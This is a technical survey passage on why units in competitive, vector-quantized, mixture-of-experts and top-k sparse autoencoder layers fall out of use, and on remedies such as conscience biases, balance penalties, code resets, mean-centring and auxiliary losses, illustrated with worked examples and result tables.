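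*Compote* (Castres Saint Martin, Calauzènes et al., 2026) applied annealing to product recommendation, where a customer's history often suggests several unrelated purchases. On Amazon video game data, each of the three heads won between 32.0% and 34.4% of test cases. The three-head network ranked the correct item among its top five recommendations in 6.06% of cases, compared with 5.73% for a one-head network of the same size.

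With annealed winner-take-all training, the average cosine similarity between the heads' output vectors was between 0.58 and 0.64 across three product categories. It was 1.00, meaning the vectors pointed in the same direction, when all heads trained equally on every example or when a learned gate chose a head for each customer. Neither comparison used winner-take-all training without annealing, so the results don't separate the effect of annealing from that of competition.

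In both applications, the soft weights only divide the learning among the heads, and each head keeps its own output. Feeding a soft blend of code vectors to a decoder is riskier. Van den Oord and colleagues tried to train their autoencoder from scratch with blends that gradually hardened into single code vectors, but the decoder always learned to undo the blending, so no real quantization took place.

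## Keeping every code in use

Competitive learning updates only the winners, which creates a feedback loop. A winning code vector moves closer to the inputs it won, so it wins similar inputs more easily next time, while the losing vectors stay where they were. In the worst case, a few codes win almost every input and most of the codebook is dead, which researchers call codebook collapse.

The same loop occurs in mixture-of-experts models. In these language models, a top-k layer called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a self-perpetuating cycle in which the router selects the better-trained experts more often and the others stay undertrained. Router designers also want even use for speed, since experts often sit on different chips and the other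 chips must wait for the busiest one.

### Why codes fall out of use

A code can go unused just because its vector starts in a bad position. In *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization*, Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) drew inputs uniformly from one disc and code vectors uniformly from another of the same size. When the discs' centres were far apart, only 2% of the code vectors were the nearest one to any input. When the discs coincided, every code vector was nearest to at least one input, and the squared error fell from 1.19 to 0.05.

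Good starting positions don't last, though, because the inputs to the competition come from an encoder that is also training. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu and colleagues blame codebook collapse on this encoder drift. Their account begins with the best case, in which k-means has placed every code vector at the centre of its cell, and follows training on one image at a time:

1. The network processes image x₁. Gradient descent changes the encoder's weights by Δθ, and the winning code vector moves toward the encoder's output for x₁.
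2. The encoder uses the same weights for every image, so its output for another image, x₂, moves too. The shift is about J(x₂)·Δθ, where J(x₂) holds the derivatives of that output with respect to the weights.
3. The code vector for x₂ did not win x₁, so it stays behind.
4. If the output for x₂ has crossed into a neighbouring cell, a different code wins when x₂ comes up.
5. A code vector that loses all its inputs this way gets no more updates, while the encoder's outputs keep moving. It may never be nearest to anything again.

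For example, suppose the encoder maps image A to 0 and image B to 2, with a code vector at each point. Each update shifts all the encoder's outputs up by 1, and the winning code vector moves to the new output for the image used in that update. After three updates on B, the outputs are at 3 and 5, but the code vectors are at 0 and 5. A is now closer to the second code vector, so the first no longer wins any inputs. If every update had used both images, the code vectors would have ended at 3 and 5, and each would still win one image.

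Larger batches should therefore reduce collapse, because more code vectors move at each step. Lu and colleagues tested this with a 64-code VQ-VAE on photographs of celebrity faces, and r-FID fell consistently as the batch size grew. This supports their account only weakly, because they plotted reconstruction quality rather than the number of codes in use, and larger batches also make the gradients less noisy.

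*NSVQ* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provided a better test by varying the drift directly, multiplying the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. At higher rates, the encoder's outputs moved further between checkpoints, and more of them changed codes. In an unprotected network, code usage then collapsed and reconstructions became far worse. In a second network, which moved losing code vectors and replaced dead ones, the outputs also moved further and changed codes more often, but code usage and reconstruction quality (measured by r-FID) stayed nearly stable. Drift seems to do little harm as long as the codebook can adapt to it.

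They also trained an ordinary autoencoder to convergence, initialized the code vectors with k-means, and only then switched on quantization. Code usage still fell, so poor initialization can't be the whole explanation.

*NSVQ* argues that collapse also causes more drift. Fewer working codes mean larger quantization errors, which make the gradient that the network copies past the codebook less accurate. This argument is plausible, but it rests on a first-order approximation, and the learning-rate test shows only the reverse effect, that drift can cause collapse.

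### Measuring collapse

The simplest measure is the share of codes that win at least once on a test set. This share can include codes that almost never win. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so with 256 codes per image, a code counts as in use if it wins just one of 12.8 million competitions.

Suppose a layer has eight codes. One wins 93% of inputs, and the other seven win 1% each. All eight are in use, so the share is 100%. The entropy is

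0.93·log₂(1/0.93) + 7 × 0.01·log₂(1/0.01) = 0.097 + 0.465 = 0.56 bits,

and the usage perplexity is 2^0.56, or about 1.5. The layer carries little more information than one with a single code, which would carry none.

Usage perplexity can't replace the share of codes in use, because very different layers can have the same perplexity:

| How often the eight codes win | Share in use | Entropy in bits | Usage perplexity |
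|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% each | 100% | 3.00 | 8.0 |
| One 93%, seven 1% each | 100% | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| One 62.7%, seven 5.3% each | 100% | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| Four 25% each, four never | 50% | 2.00 | 4.0 |

The layers in the last two rows carry the same amount of information but have different problems. In the third row, every code still receives updates and could improve with more training. In the fourth row, half the codes are dead, and ordinary training won't revive them.

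The share of codes used and the usage perplexity can also rank methods differently. Fang and colleagues trained VQ-VAEs with 16,384 codes on ImageNet. A method that resets dead codes used 22.2% of the codebook, while a running-average codebook used 14.5%. But the resetting method had a lower usage perplexity, 1,466 compared with 1,862, and slightly worse reconstructions.

Papers on routers usually report the maximal violation, or MaxVio, which is the busiest expert's load divided by its fair share, minus 1. MaxVio is 0 when all loads are equal. For the layer whose top code wins 93% of inputs, it is 0.93/0.125 − 1 = 6.44.

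### Handicapping frequent winners

Rumelhart and Zipser knew about units that never win and proposed two remedies. In the first, losing units also move toward each input, at a much lower rate than the winner. In the second, each unit has a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. In *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (1988), DeSieno objected that the first remedy pulls the units toward the average of all inputs, and developed the second into a mechanism that is still in use.

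DeSieno's layer keeps a running estimate p_i of how often unit i is nearest to the input. Each of the N units gets a bias

b_i = C(1/N − p_i),

and the unit with the smallest value of ‖x − e_i‖² − b_i moves toward the input. The bias determines only which unit learns. The layer's output still comes from the unit that is actually nearest.

DeSieno tested the conscience with 15 units, C = 10 and inputs between 0 and 1 that were concentrated near 0. A unit that never wins then has a bias of 10/15 = 0.67, and one that wins 20% of the time has a bias of −1.33. The gap of 2 is larger than any squared distance between two points in this range, so the first unit beats the second for any input. All the units started at 0.5. They won about equally often after 3,200 inputs with the conscience, but had still not spread out properly after 32,000 without it.

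DeSieno also removed all inputs between 0.2 and 0.4. The gap caused no problem with a conscience, but without one, a single unit crossed it and then won every input on the far side.

Shinozaki used the same bias in a deep competitive network, with C = 5. *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing* (Hines, Nordström and Barron, 2026) uses a variant that divides a unit's score by a number that grows once the unit is active more often than a target rate. With a target of 5%, a unit active on 30% of inputs has its score divided by 1.5.

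Mixture-of-experts models now use nearly the same mechanism. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) adds a bias to each expert's score before the router picks the top k. After each batch, the bias goes down by a fixed step u if the expert received more than the average number of tokens, and up by u if it received fewer. The bias affects which experts run but not how much weight their outputs get, and it sends no gradient into the network.

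In a model with a billion parameters, this method gave a MaxVio of 0.04, compared with 0.72 for a balance penalty. The model also predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 9.50 instead of 9.56. (Text perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better, unlike usage perplexity.) Results were similar with three billion parameters. With a step size u of 0.0001, the biases adapted too slowly early in training, and with 0.01 they fluctuated too much later on, so Wang and colleagues chose 0.001.

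Many of the leading open language models of 2026, including DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3, use this bias, but it can adjust too slowly to keep the experts balanced. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, trained small models with Muon, the optimizer that most leading open mixture-of-experts models now use. Soon after learning-rate warmup, the busiest expert in the first such layer averaged four to seven times its fair share of tokens. The inputs to that router shared a large component, which shifted the experts' scores in the same way for every token. With a step of 0.001, two biases can move apart by at most 0.002 per batch, so cancelling a shared gap of 0.2 between two experts' scores takes at least 100 batches. Subtracting the average input before the router removed the overload and changed the loss by less than 0.003.

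Larger models can have the same problem for much longer. Hernanz cites the report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model trained with a different optimizer and both a bias and a balance penalty. The busiest expert in its first mixture-of-experts layer had 4.8 times its fair share early in training and about 12 times after 12 trillion tokens, while the ratio in the median layer stayed near 1.2.

### Penalizing uneven use

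The older remedy for routers adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = αN·Σ_i f_i P_i,

where f_i is the share of inputs that unit i wins, P_i is its average softmax probability and α sets the strength. The share f_i comes from hard choices and has no useful derivative, so the gradient flows through P_i. It pushes each unit's probability down in proportion to how often the unit wins. If P_i equals f_i, the sum is smallest when all units win equally often, and N·Σ_i f_i P_i is then 1. For the layer whose top code wins 93% of inputs, it is 6.9.

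An entropy penalty works in much the same way, by favouring a high entropy of the average probabilities P_i. Averaging over inputs is essential, because favouring a high entropy for each input separately would make each choice less certain, when a winner-take-all layer needs each choice to be more certain.

Choosing α is difficult. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 0.01 and found that weak penalties left the experts unbalanced, while strong ones made the language model noticeably worse. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) attributes this kind of harm to gradients from the balancing penalty that conflict with specialization.

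Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, found a likely mechanism. The language-modelling loss changes an expert's router weights only for tokens that the expert receives, so these weights come to summarize those tokens. The balance penalty changes every expert's router weights for every token, which adds the same average direction to all of them. At three layers of a billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between experts' router weights was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the penalty, compared with 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias. The penalized run also had a second penalty on the size of the scores, so the balance penalty may not account for the whole difference.

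They also replaced the learned router with a codebook. Each expert had a code vector, which was a running average of the tokens it had received, and a balancing bias. These are the results after 50 billion tokens:

| Balancing method | MaxVio | Text perplexity in training |
|---|---|---|
| Balance penalty | 0.526 | 15.09 |
| Bias | 0.084 | 15.01 |
| Bias and a penalty within each sequence | 0.102 | 15.03 |
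| Code vectors and bias | 0.037 | 15.40 |

The codebook router had the most even loads, but its text perplexity was 2.6% higher than the learned router's with the same kind of bias. The gap was largest for rare tokens and disappeared for the most frequent ones, which makes sense if averages represent typical tokens better than unusual ones.

It is still unclear whether a bias also needs a penalty. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's developers got better results from combining a bias with a weak penalty than from either one alone. Ahrac and colleagues saw no benefit from the combination, but they tested only one small model configuration.

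### Resetting dead codes

A more direct remedy is to move dead code vectors to where the data are. Reyhanian and Wiskott (2026), in *Is Hierarchical Quantization Essential for Optimal Reconstruction?*, counted each code's wins over the last ten batches. If a code had too few, they replaced its vector with an average of recent encoder outputs. They tried thresholds from one to five wins, and a threshold of two worked best.

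Reyhanian and Wiskott investigated why hierarchical VQ-VAEs reconstruct images better than ordinary ones. Their hierarchical model encoded each ImageNet photograph as a 64 × 64 grid of codes and a coarser 32 × 32 grid. The coarse grid came from the same features as the fine one, so it had no independent information about the image. They suspected that the ordinary model did worse only because more of its codes were dead.

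Resets improved reconstruction in both models and made code usage more even, as did replacing 64-dimensional code vectors with four times as many 16-dimensional ones. In the best comparison, with 8,192 code vectors of eight dimensions in total, the single-level model reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 35.3 decibels and the hierarchical model 35.8 (higher is better). The researchers conclude that hierarchy isn't necessary for good reconstruction.

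The hierarchical model still stayed ahead in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 0.5 decibels. This remaining gap may come from the extra capacity of its codes, which would strengthen Reyhanian and Wiskott's conclusion. They matched the total size of the codebooks and of the encoder outputs, but not the capacity of the codes. The single-level model has 4,096 codes per image with 8,192 possible values each, or 53,248 bits. The hierarchical one has 5,120 codes with 4,096 possible values each, or 61,440 bits, which is 15% more.

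Resets don't always keep the codes in a large codebook in use. The reset method that Fang and colleagues tested used only 4.1% of its codes with a codebook of 100,000. At that size, its quantizer also took about 16 times as long per training step as ordinary vector quantization. A reset moves a code vector to a position that is good at the time, but the code can fall out of use again if the encoder keeps changing.

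### Moving the losers too

NS-VQ, the rule from *Beyond Stationarity* that also pulls losing code vectors toward the input, is meant to prevent the lag itself. Ideally, each losing code vector would move as far as its own inputs have just moved. Computing those shifts exactly takes too much work, so Lu and colleagues assume that nearby outputs move in similar ways. They first derived a version that moves the losers by a fraction of the winner's shift, then found that simply pulling them toward the input worked better. The pull's range shrinks after every epoch, which limits the distortion that DeSieno objected to.

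*NSVQ* uses a similar method but sets the strength of each pull with a softmax of the negative squared distances. Suppose the winner is at a squared distance of 1 from the input and two losers are at 1.5 and 4. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, so the nearer loser gets about 12 times the weight of the farther one. The decoder still receives only the winner, so the bottleneck is unchanged.

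A code vector at a squared distance of 20 would have a weight of about 3 in a billion, so this rule can stop nearby codes from dying but can't rescue distant ones. *NSVQ* therefore also replaces dead codes. Later, once the commitment loss has stopped falling for ten epochs, it freezes the encoder to end the drift. The results for 65,536 codes on ImageNet show what each step adds:

| Training method | Codes in use | r-FID |
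|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VQGAN | 1.4% | 3.74 |
| Losers move too | 99.1% | 2.58 |
| Losers move, dead codes replaced | 100% | 2.24 |
| Encoder then frozen, no warm-up | 99.1% | 2.59 |
| Encoder then frozen, with warm-up | 100% | 2.10 |

Almost all the gain in code usage comes from moving the losing codes. Freezing the encoder helped only when the codebook and decoder had a warm-up period to adapt to the fixed encoder before adversarial training resumed.

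If a fixed encoder is so helpful, a designer might train an ordinary autoencoder first and then run k-means on its outputs. Lu and colleagues raise this possibility in *Beyond Stationarity* but say they know of no study that settles the question. They suggest that quantizing during training may stop the autoencoder from just copying its input.

### Sharing one transformation

Another way to move all the code vectors is to make them depend on the same weights. SimVQ, the method in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer* (2024), starts with random vectors c_j, freezes them and learns a single matrix W. The code vectors are e_j = c_j W. When code w wins an encoder output z, a gradient step on W with learning rate η moves every code vector by

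Δe_j = η(c_j·c_w)(z − e_w).

Codes whose frozen vectors are similar to the winner's move with it, and codes with opposite vectors move the other way. The codebook therefore stretches and turns as a whole, and even codes that never win keep moving. The method needs the vectors to stay frozen because, if they train as well, they can fit the data directly while W has little effect, and collapse can return.

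Lu and colleagues point out that a matrix can't put every code vector where k-means would. In one dimension, W is a single number that can only stretch, shrink or flip the codebook. Their second method, TransVQ, applies a small transformer block to the frozen vectors instead of a matrix, which can also change the codebook nonlinearly.

In tests on face photographs with 8,912 codes, SimVQ had an r-FID of 14.37 and TransVQ 13.70 when the codes had 64 dimensions and W had 4,096 adjustable numbers. With three-dimensional codes, W has only nine, and the gap was wider, with SimVQ at 21.69 and TransVQ at 17.35. All four networks used every code. TransVQ takes more computation, but replacing its transformer block with a simpler two-layer network made it much faster and only slightly worse.

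### Matching the two distributions

Fang and colleagues treat collapse as a mismatch between two clouds of points, the encoder's outputs and the code vectors. They add a loss that measures the distance between the clouds as if both were Gaussian. In one dimension, with means m₁ and m₂ and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, this distance is

√((m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)²).

The general version, the quadratic Wasserstein distance, uses the full covariance matrices. Every code vector contributes to the mean and covariance of the codebook, so each receives a gradient, however far it is from the data. The encoder receives no gradient from this loss, so the loss does not constrain the distribution of its outputs.

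On ImageNet with 16,384 codes, this extra loss raised usage from 2.5% to 100% and usage perplexity from 361 to 15,539, while the reconstruction loss fell from 0.0294 to 0.0242. With 100,000 codes, usage rose from 0.4% to 100% and the reconstruction loss fell from 0.0295 to 0.0223. The ordinary VQ-VAE used only about 400 codes at either size, so enlarging its codebook did not reduce its reconstruction loss. The extra loss added about 0.1 seconds to a quantizer training step that took 0.66 seconds with 100,000 codes.

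The Gaussian assumption could be a problem for data in well-separated clusters, since two distributions can have the same mean and covariance but different shapes. Fang and colleagues checked the encoder's outputs on face images and found them close to Gaussian except in the extreme tails. A version without the assumption performed about equally well but took more computation.

### When full usage doesn't improve reconstruction

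A codebook with the lowest possible quantization error uses all its codes, unless that error is zero. If a code were idle, moving it onto a badly represented input would reduce the error. But using every code doesn't guarantee the lowest error, because codes can all win sometimes and still be poorly placed.

In *NSVQ*, seven methods all used 100% of about 65,000 codes on ImageNet, but their r-FID ranged from 2.10 to 2.88. *Beyond Stationarity* reports a more extreme case with codebooks of 64 vectors, each with 64 dimensions. A running-average codebook used every code and had an r-FID of 159, while a VQGAN variant that used 66% of its codes had an r-FID of 24. An r-FID of 159 is so poor that something else probably went wrong in training, but the problem could not be seen from the usage figure.

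Full usage doesn't guarantee better generated images either. In *NSVQ*, Lu and colleagues trained the same image generator on codes from different tokenizers and measured FID, which compares generated images with real ones. In the reconstruction test with the same codebook size, SimVQ had used all its codes and an ordinary VQGAN only 1.4%, yet SimVQ's codes gave an FID of 20.1, slightly worse than the VQGAN's 19.6. The best tokenizer, NSVQ, reached 16.6. Each FID comes from only 5,000 images, so the difference between SimVQ and VQGAN may be noise, but using 70 times as many codes clearly brought no large benefit.

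Measuring usage is therefore most helpful for detecting when a layer wastes capacity by leaving codes unused. Even if the layer uses most of its codes, they may not be good ones.

### What forced balance costs

Most of the balancing methods push the network to use all codes equally, but real categories are rarely equal in size. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) shows that a common balance penalty, the sum of squared average probabilities, is minimized only when all units are equally active, and argues that this hinders specialization.

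Suppose 90 inputs are at 0 and 10 are at 10, and the layer has two codes. Left alone, the codes settle at 0 and 10, and the error is zero. One code wins 90% of inputs, so the usage perplexity is only 1.4. Now suppose that each code has to win exactly 50 inputs. The second code must take 40 of the inputs at 0 along with the 10 at 10, and it moves to their average, which is 2. The mean squared error rises to

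(40 × 2² + 10 × 8²)/100 = 8,

almost as high as the 9 that a single code would give. The usage perplexity is now a perfect 2. But the information that the code carries about which group an input belongs to has fallen from 0.47 bits to 0.11, because four-fifths of the second code's inputs now come from the wrong group.

Real penalties and biases are softer than this, and the evidence of harm is mixed. Wang and colleagues got both more even loads and slightly better predictions by switching from a penalty to a bias. In language models, the harm seems to come largely from the penalty's gradients rather than from even use itself. DeSieno's mechanism has a milder drawback, a lasting bias that makes units in dense regions of the data less sensitive.

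Balancing a router's load may sacrifice some specialization for speed. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may need uneven specialization, while the hardware works best with even loads. A codebook doesn't have this hardware constraint, so its designer only needs to keep every code in use and can let some codes be used more often than others.

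Spare codes also reduce the error that balancing causes. With ten codes instead of two, nine could share the large group and one could represent the small group. Each code would then win 10% of inputs and the layer would represent both groups without error, but nine of the codes would mean the same thing.

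## Why units in top-k layers never fire, and what revives them

Codes in a codebook often die because the encoder's outputs keep changing while the code vectors that aren't selected stay fixed. A top-k sparse autoencoder works on the activations of a network that has finished training, so its inputs don't drift. Most of its units can still be dead, in some cases before the autoencoder's training begins.

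### Training a top-k sparse autoencoder

The input to a sparse autoencoder is a list x of d numbers, the activations of one layer of another network for one token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, developed a training method for the top-k version that many later researchers adopted. The network has n units, usually many more than d, and computes

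- the scores, a = W_enc(x − b)
- the code, z = TopK(a)
- the reconstruction, x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Training minimizes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The bias vector b shifts the input before the competition and shifts the reconstruction back afterwards. Earlier sparse autoencoders used a penalty on the sum of the active values instead of a competition, which also shrank those values towards zero. A top-k layer doesn't need the penalty, because k sets the number of active units directly.

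Let w_i be unit i's row of W_enc and v_i its column of W_dec. If the unit wins, the gradients of the loss are

- −2z_i(x − x̂) for v_i
- −2(v_i·(x − x̂))(x − b) for w_i.

A unit in a top-k layer loses when its activation is not among the k largest, and its output and gradient are then both zero. A unit that loses on every input therefore keeps its starting weights, and it can win only if something else in the network changes.

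Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of units died without any remedy, counting a unit as dead if it hadn't fired (given a nonzero output) in 10 million tokens. They cite an earlier autoencoder with 34 million units, of which only 12 million were alive. To prevent this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that w_i and v_i start in the same direction, and added an auxiliary loss for dead units. With both remedies, 7% of units (about a million) were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million units trained on GPT-4.

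### Two routes to death

Most top-k autoencoders also set negative scores to 0. A unit can then be dead because its score is never positive, or because it is sometimes positive but never among the k highest.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain why dead units are common in some networks and rare in others. With identical settings, they got almost no dead units on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

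The layers with many dead units had a few dimensions with large, nearly constant activations. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A unit with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets +10 from it on every input, and a unit with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The other dimensions rarely offset this difference, so the first unit is always active and the second never is.

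More generally, let μ be the mean activation vector. At the start of training b is zero, and the score splits into two parts:

w_i·x = w_i·μ + w_i·(x − μ).

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input. The second, the signal, depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size by

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖,

where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. When γ is large, the shift mostly decides which units win.

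### How many units start out dead

The share of dead units at the start follows from γ in four steps:

1. Each w_i starts as a random vector of length 1. Across units, the shift then has a roughly normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d.
2. For a single unit, the signal varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. In N inputs, its highest value is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26.
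3. The score is never positive if the shift is below −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts gives the share of such units, Φ(−C/γ).
4. To win, a unit must beat the kth highest score instead of zero. When γ is large, nearly the same k units have the highest scores on every input, so this threshold is close to t_k‖μ‖/√d, with t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n). The share of units that never reach it is Φ(t_k − C/γ).

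The number of dimensions d cancels out. It also doesn't matter whether one dimension or several contribute to the length of μ.

For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 3, C/γ is 1.42, so the first formula gives Φ(−1.42), or about 8%, for the share of units whose score is never positive. The second gives Φ(1.00), or about 84%, for the share that never reach the threshold. The 84% includes the 8%, because the threshold is positive. The other 76 percentage points are units that have positive scores on some inputs but never rank in the top k.

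| γ | Score never positive | Never among the top 64, in total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

In the limit, half the units have a negative shift and can never be positive, and the same 64 units win on every input.

Simon and colleagues compared the formulas with untrained autoencoders on 454 model-layer combinations from 19 language, image, protein and DNA models. γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share of units that were never positive and 0.89 with the share that lost the competition. The calculated shares can also be close to the measured ones. For AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, the second formula gives 98%, and about 98% of units started out dead.

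Simon and colleagues rescaled every token's activations to the same length before measuring γ, since multiplying all of a token's scores by one number doesn't change their order. Without that step, the correlation within the image model DINOv3-7B had the wrong sign, −0.61. The formulas assume that the signal is normally distributed. In layer 29 of ESM3, the highest signal was typically 8 standard deviations above zero, instead of the 4.3 expected from a normal distribution, so some units with strongly negative shifts were still alive. In ESM3 and a related model, some layers had 5–15% fewer never-positive units than the formula predicts.

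### Why training revives some units quickly and others slowly

The bias b could cancel the shift if it learned to equal μ. Simon and colleagues tracked this process in small autoencoders with 100 units and artificial data, where they could set γ. At γ = 20, units that were dead only because others outranked them revived within about 200,000 training steps. Units whose scores were never positive revived much more slowly, and some were still dead after 2 million steps.

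An outranked unit can start winning when the current winners' scores fall. The winners receive gradients, and they first grow to reconstruct the mean, then shrink. A unit whose score is always negative can revive only if b changes. When Simon and colleagues froze b, the outranked units revived almost as before, but the units with negative scores never did.

The bias b learns slowly because its gradient does not grow with μ, while an encoder weight's gradient does, since it includes the input as a factor. The winners therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have moved b. At γ = 20, b reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps with every weight frozen, but only 87% after a million steps with the weights training as usual. At γ of 30 or more, b covered 50–70% of the distance to μ in 2 million steps, and 75–90% of units were still dead.

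Training also kills some units. As the winners' scores shrink, the threshold falls and outranked units can enter the top k, but the same change pushes some active units below zero. These new deaths offset about half of the revivals at γ = 20 and nearly all of them at γ = 30. The total number of dead units can therefore stay flat while many units revive and many others die. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of outranked units fell by 79 percentage points and the share of never-positive units rose by 76.

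Since b has to cover the whole distance to the mean vector μ, recovery depends on the length of μ as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, but μ is about 160 times longer in AlphaFold3. Both started with about 98% of units dead. After the same amount of training, the share was still 98% for AlphaFold3 but had fallen to 83% for ESM3.

### Subtracting the mean

If the mean is the problem, the simplest remedy is to set b to μ before training. This makes the shift zero for every unit and adds no computation at inference. When Simon and colleagues did this without an auxiliary loss, the share of units that started out dead fell from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. The share hardly changed on models with a low γ, such as GPT-2, as expected if the mean is the cause.

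The ordinary average can be a bad choice of centre, because a few tokens with extremely large activations can pull it away from the rest. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The two centres were nearly the same for 15 of the 19 models. For the other four, these are the shares of dead units at the start, in the layer where the choice mattered most:

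| Model | No centring | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In a top-k layer trained on activations from Evo1, a DNA model, 17% of units were never positive before centring, and another 79% never ranked in the top k. After centring, every unit was positive for some input, but 73% still never ranked in the top k, and 58% were dead after training. Four directions contain 99% of the variance in Evo1's 4,096-dimensional activations. Units aligned with those directions have the most variable scores, so they take most of the top k places. Whitening the data, which rescales it to have equal variance in every direction, reduced the share of dead units at the start of training to zero.

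Units can also die later in training for reasons unrelated to the mean, such as too high a learning rate. Simon and colleagues describe another cause that earlier researchers had found in Adam, a common optimizer that keeps running averages of each weight's gradients. These averages go stale while a unit is inactive. If the unit then wins once, it can get an oversized update that makes it inactive again.

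### Making dead units rebuild the error

The auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues gives dead units a separate task, which is to reconstruct whatever the live units missed. The network computes the error e = x − x̂ and picks the dead units with the highest scores, often about half as many as the input has dimensions. It uses their scores and decoder columns to make an estimate ê of the error, and training minimizes

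‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

with α commonly set to 1/32. Implementations usually treat e as a constant, so this extra term can't change the main reconstruction through the live units.

For example, suppose the error is (0, 1), and a single dead unit has a score of 0.2 and the decoder column (0.6, 0.8). Its estimate is (0.12, 0.16), which leaves a remainder of (−0.12, 0.84). The derivative of the squared remainder with respect to the score is −1.2, so gradient descent raises the score. The gradient with respect to the decoder column is (0.048, −0.336), so descent turns the column towards (0, 1). The unit becomes more active on this kind of input and better at reducing the error when it is active.

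If the score had been −0.2, the usual version would have set it to 0, making the estimate and both derivatives zero as well. The auxiliary loss can therefore train a unit whose score is positive but too low to make the top k, but it has no direct effect on a unit whose score is never positive.

The method is easy to adapt to other kinds of competition. Zhuo and colleagues use transcoders in which units from all layers compete for one budget. To revive dead units, they run the same pooled competition among those units only and train the winners to reconstruct the errors in every layer. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss to units that are underused but not yet dead.

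Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, report one of the largest improvements. They trained autoencoders with 9,216 units on text embeddings from Google's Gemini model, so that they could use the sparse codes to find medical documents. The auxiliary loss cut the average number of dead units from 2,713 to 38 with k = 64, and from 1,296 to 184 with k = 128. They had already set b to the geometric median, so the mean probably didn't cause these units to die, and the auxiliary loss had a better chance of reviving them.

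However, the revived units didn't improve the search results. On the collection used for training, results were about the same with and without the auxiliary loss. On five other collections, tested at both values of k, three of the ten results got worse and seven stayed about the same. In the largest drop, the ranking quality score fell from 39.6 to 33.1 out of 100. This is possibly because the auxiliary loss trains units to reconstruct whatever is left over, which may not help match questions with documents.

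The auxiliary loss is least effective where γ is high. In the worst cases among Simon and colleagues' trained autoencoders, at least 75% of units stayed dead even with the loss. In a middle layer of ESM3 with a γ of about 8, it lowered the share of dead units from around 75% to 25%, while centring kept it near zero. They found that the auxiliary loss didn't make b learn faster. It helped mainly by keeping outranked units from falling below zero when the threshold dropped. This worked up to a γ of about 20 in the artificial data, but at 30 the drop was too steep, and most of the units that were never positive were already negative at the start.

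*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that autoencoders with a low k took much longer to revive their dead units, especially those with many units, and that some never used all their units. A low k lets fewer units fire at once, which raises the threshold t_k.

A low count of dead units isn't always due to the auxiliary loss. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), at most 3 of an autoencoder's 16,384 units were dead at any recorded checkpoint. Training included an auxiliary loss that switched off whenever no unit was dead, and it was on at only the last two of those checkpoints.

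### Scoring by direction instead of length

An ordinary score depends on the length of the input as well as its direction:

w_i·x = ‖w_i‖ ‖x‖ cos(x, w_i).

When a layer picks its winners across a whole batch, a poor match to a long input can outrank a good match to a short one. Suppose all rows have length 1. A unit with a cosine of 0.2 to an input of length 10 scores 2.0, while a unit with a cosine of 0.9 to an input of length 2 scores only 1.8.

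Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that this is the wrong way to rank units for most modern language models, which rescale activations to a standard length before each component reads them. The length therefore has little effect on what the model computes next. Their alternative score is

s_i = exp(c_i)·‖x − b‖^(h_i)·cos(x − b, w_i) + β_i,

where c_i, h_i and β_i are learned numbers. With h_i = 0, the length has no effect, and with h_i = 1, the score is the ordinary product again, apart from a constant factor. If h_i is 0.26 and the other two numbers are zero, the scores in the example become 0.36 and 1.08, and the good match wins.

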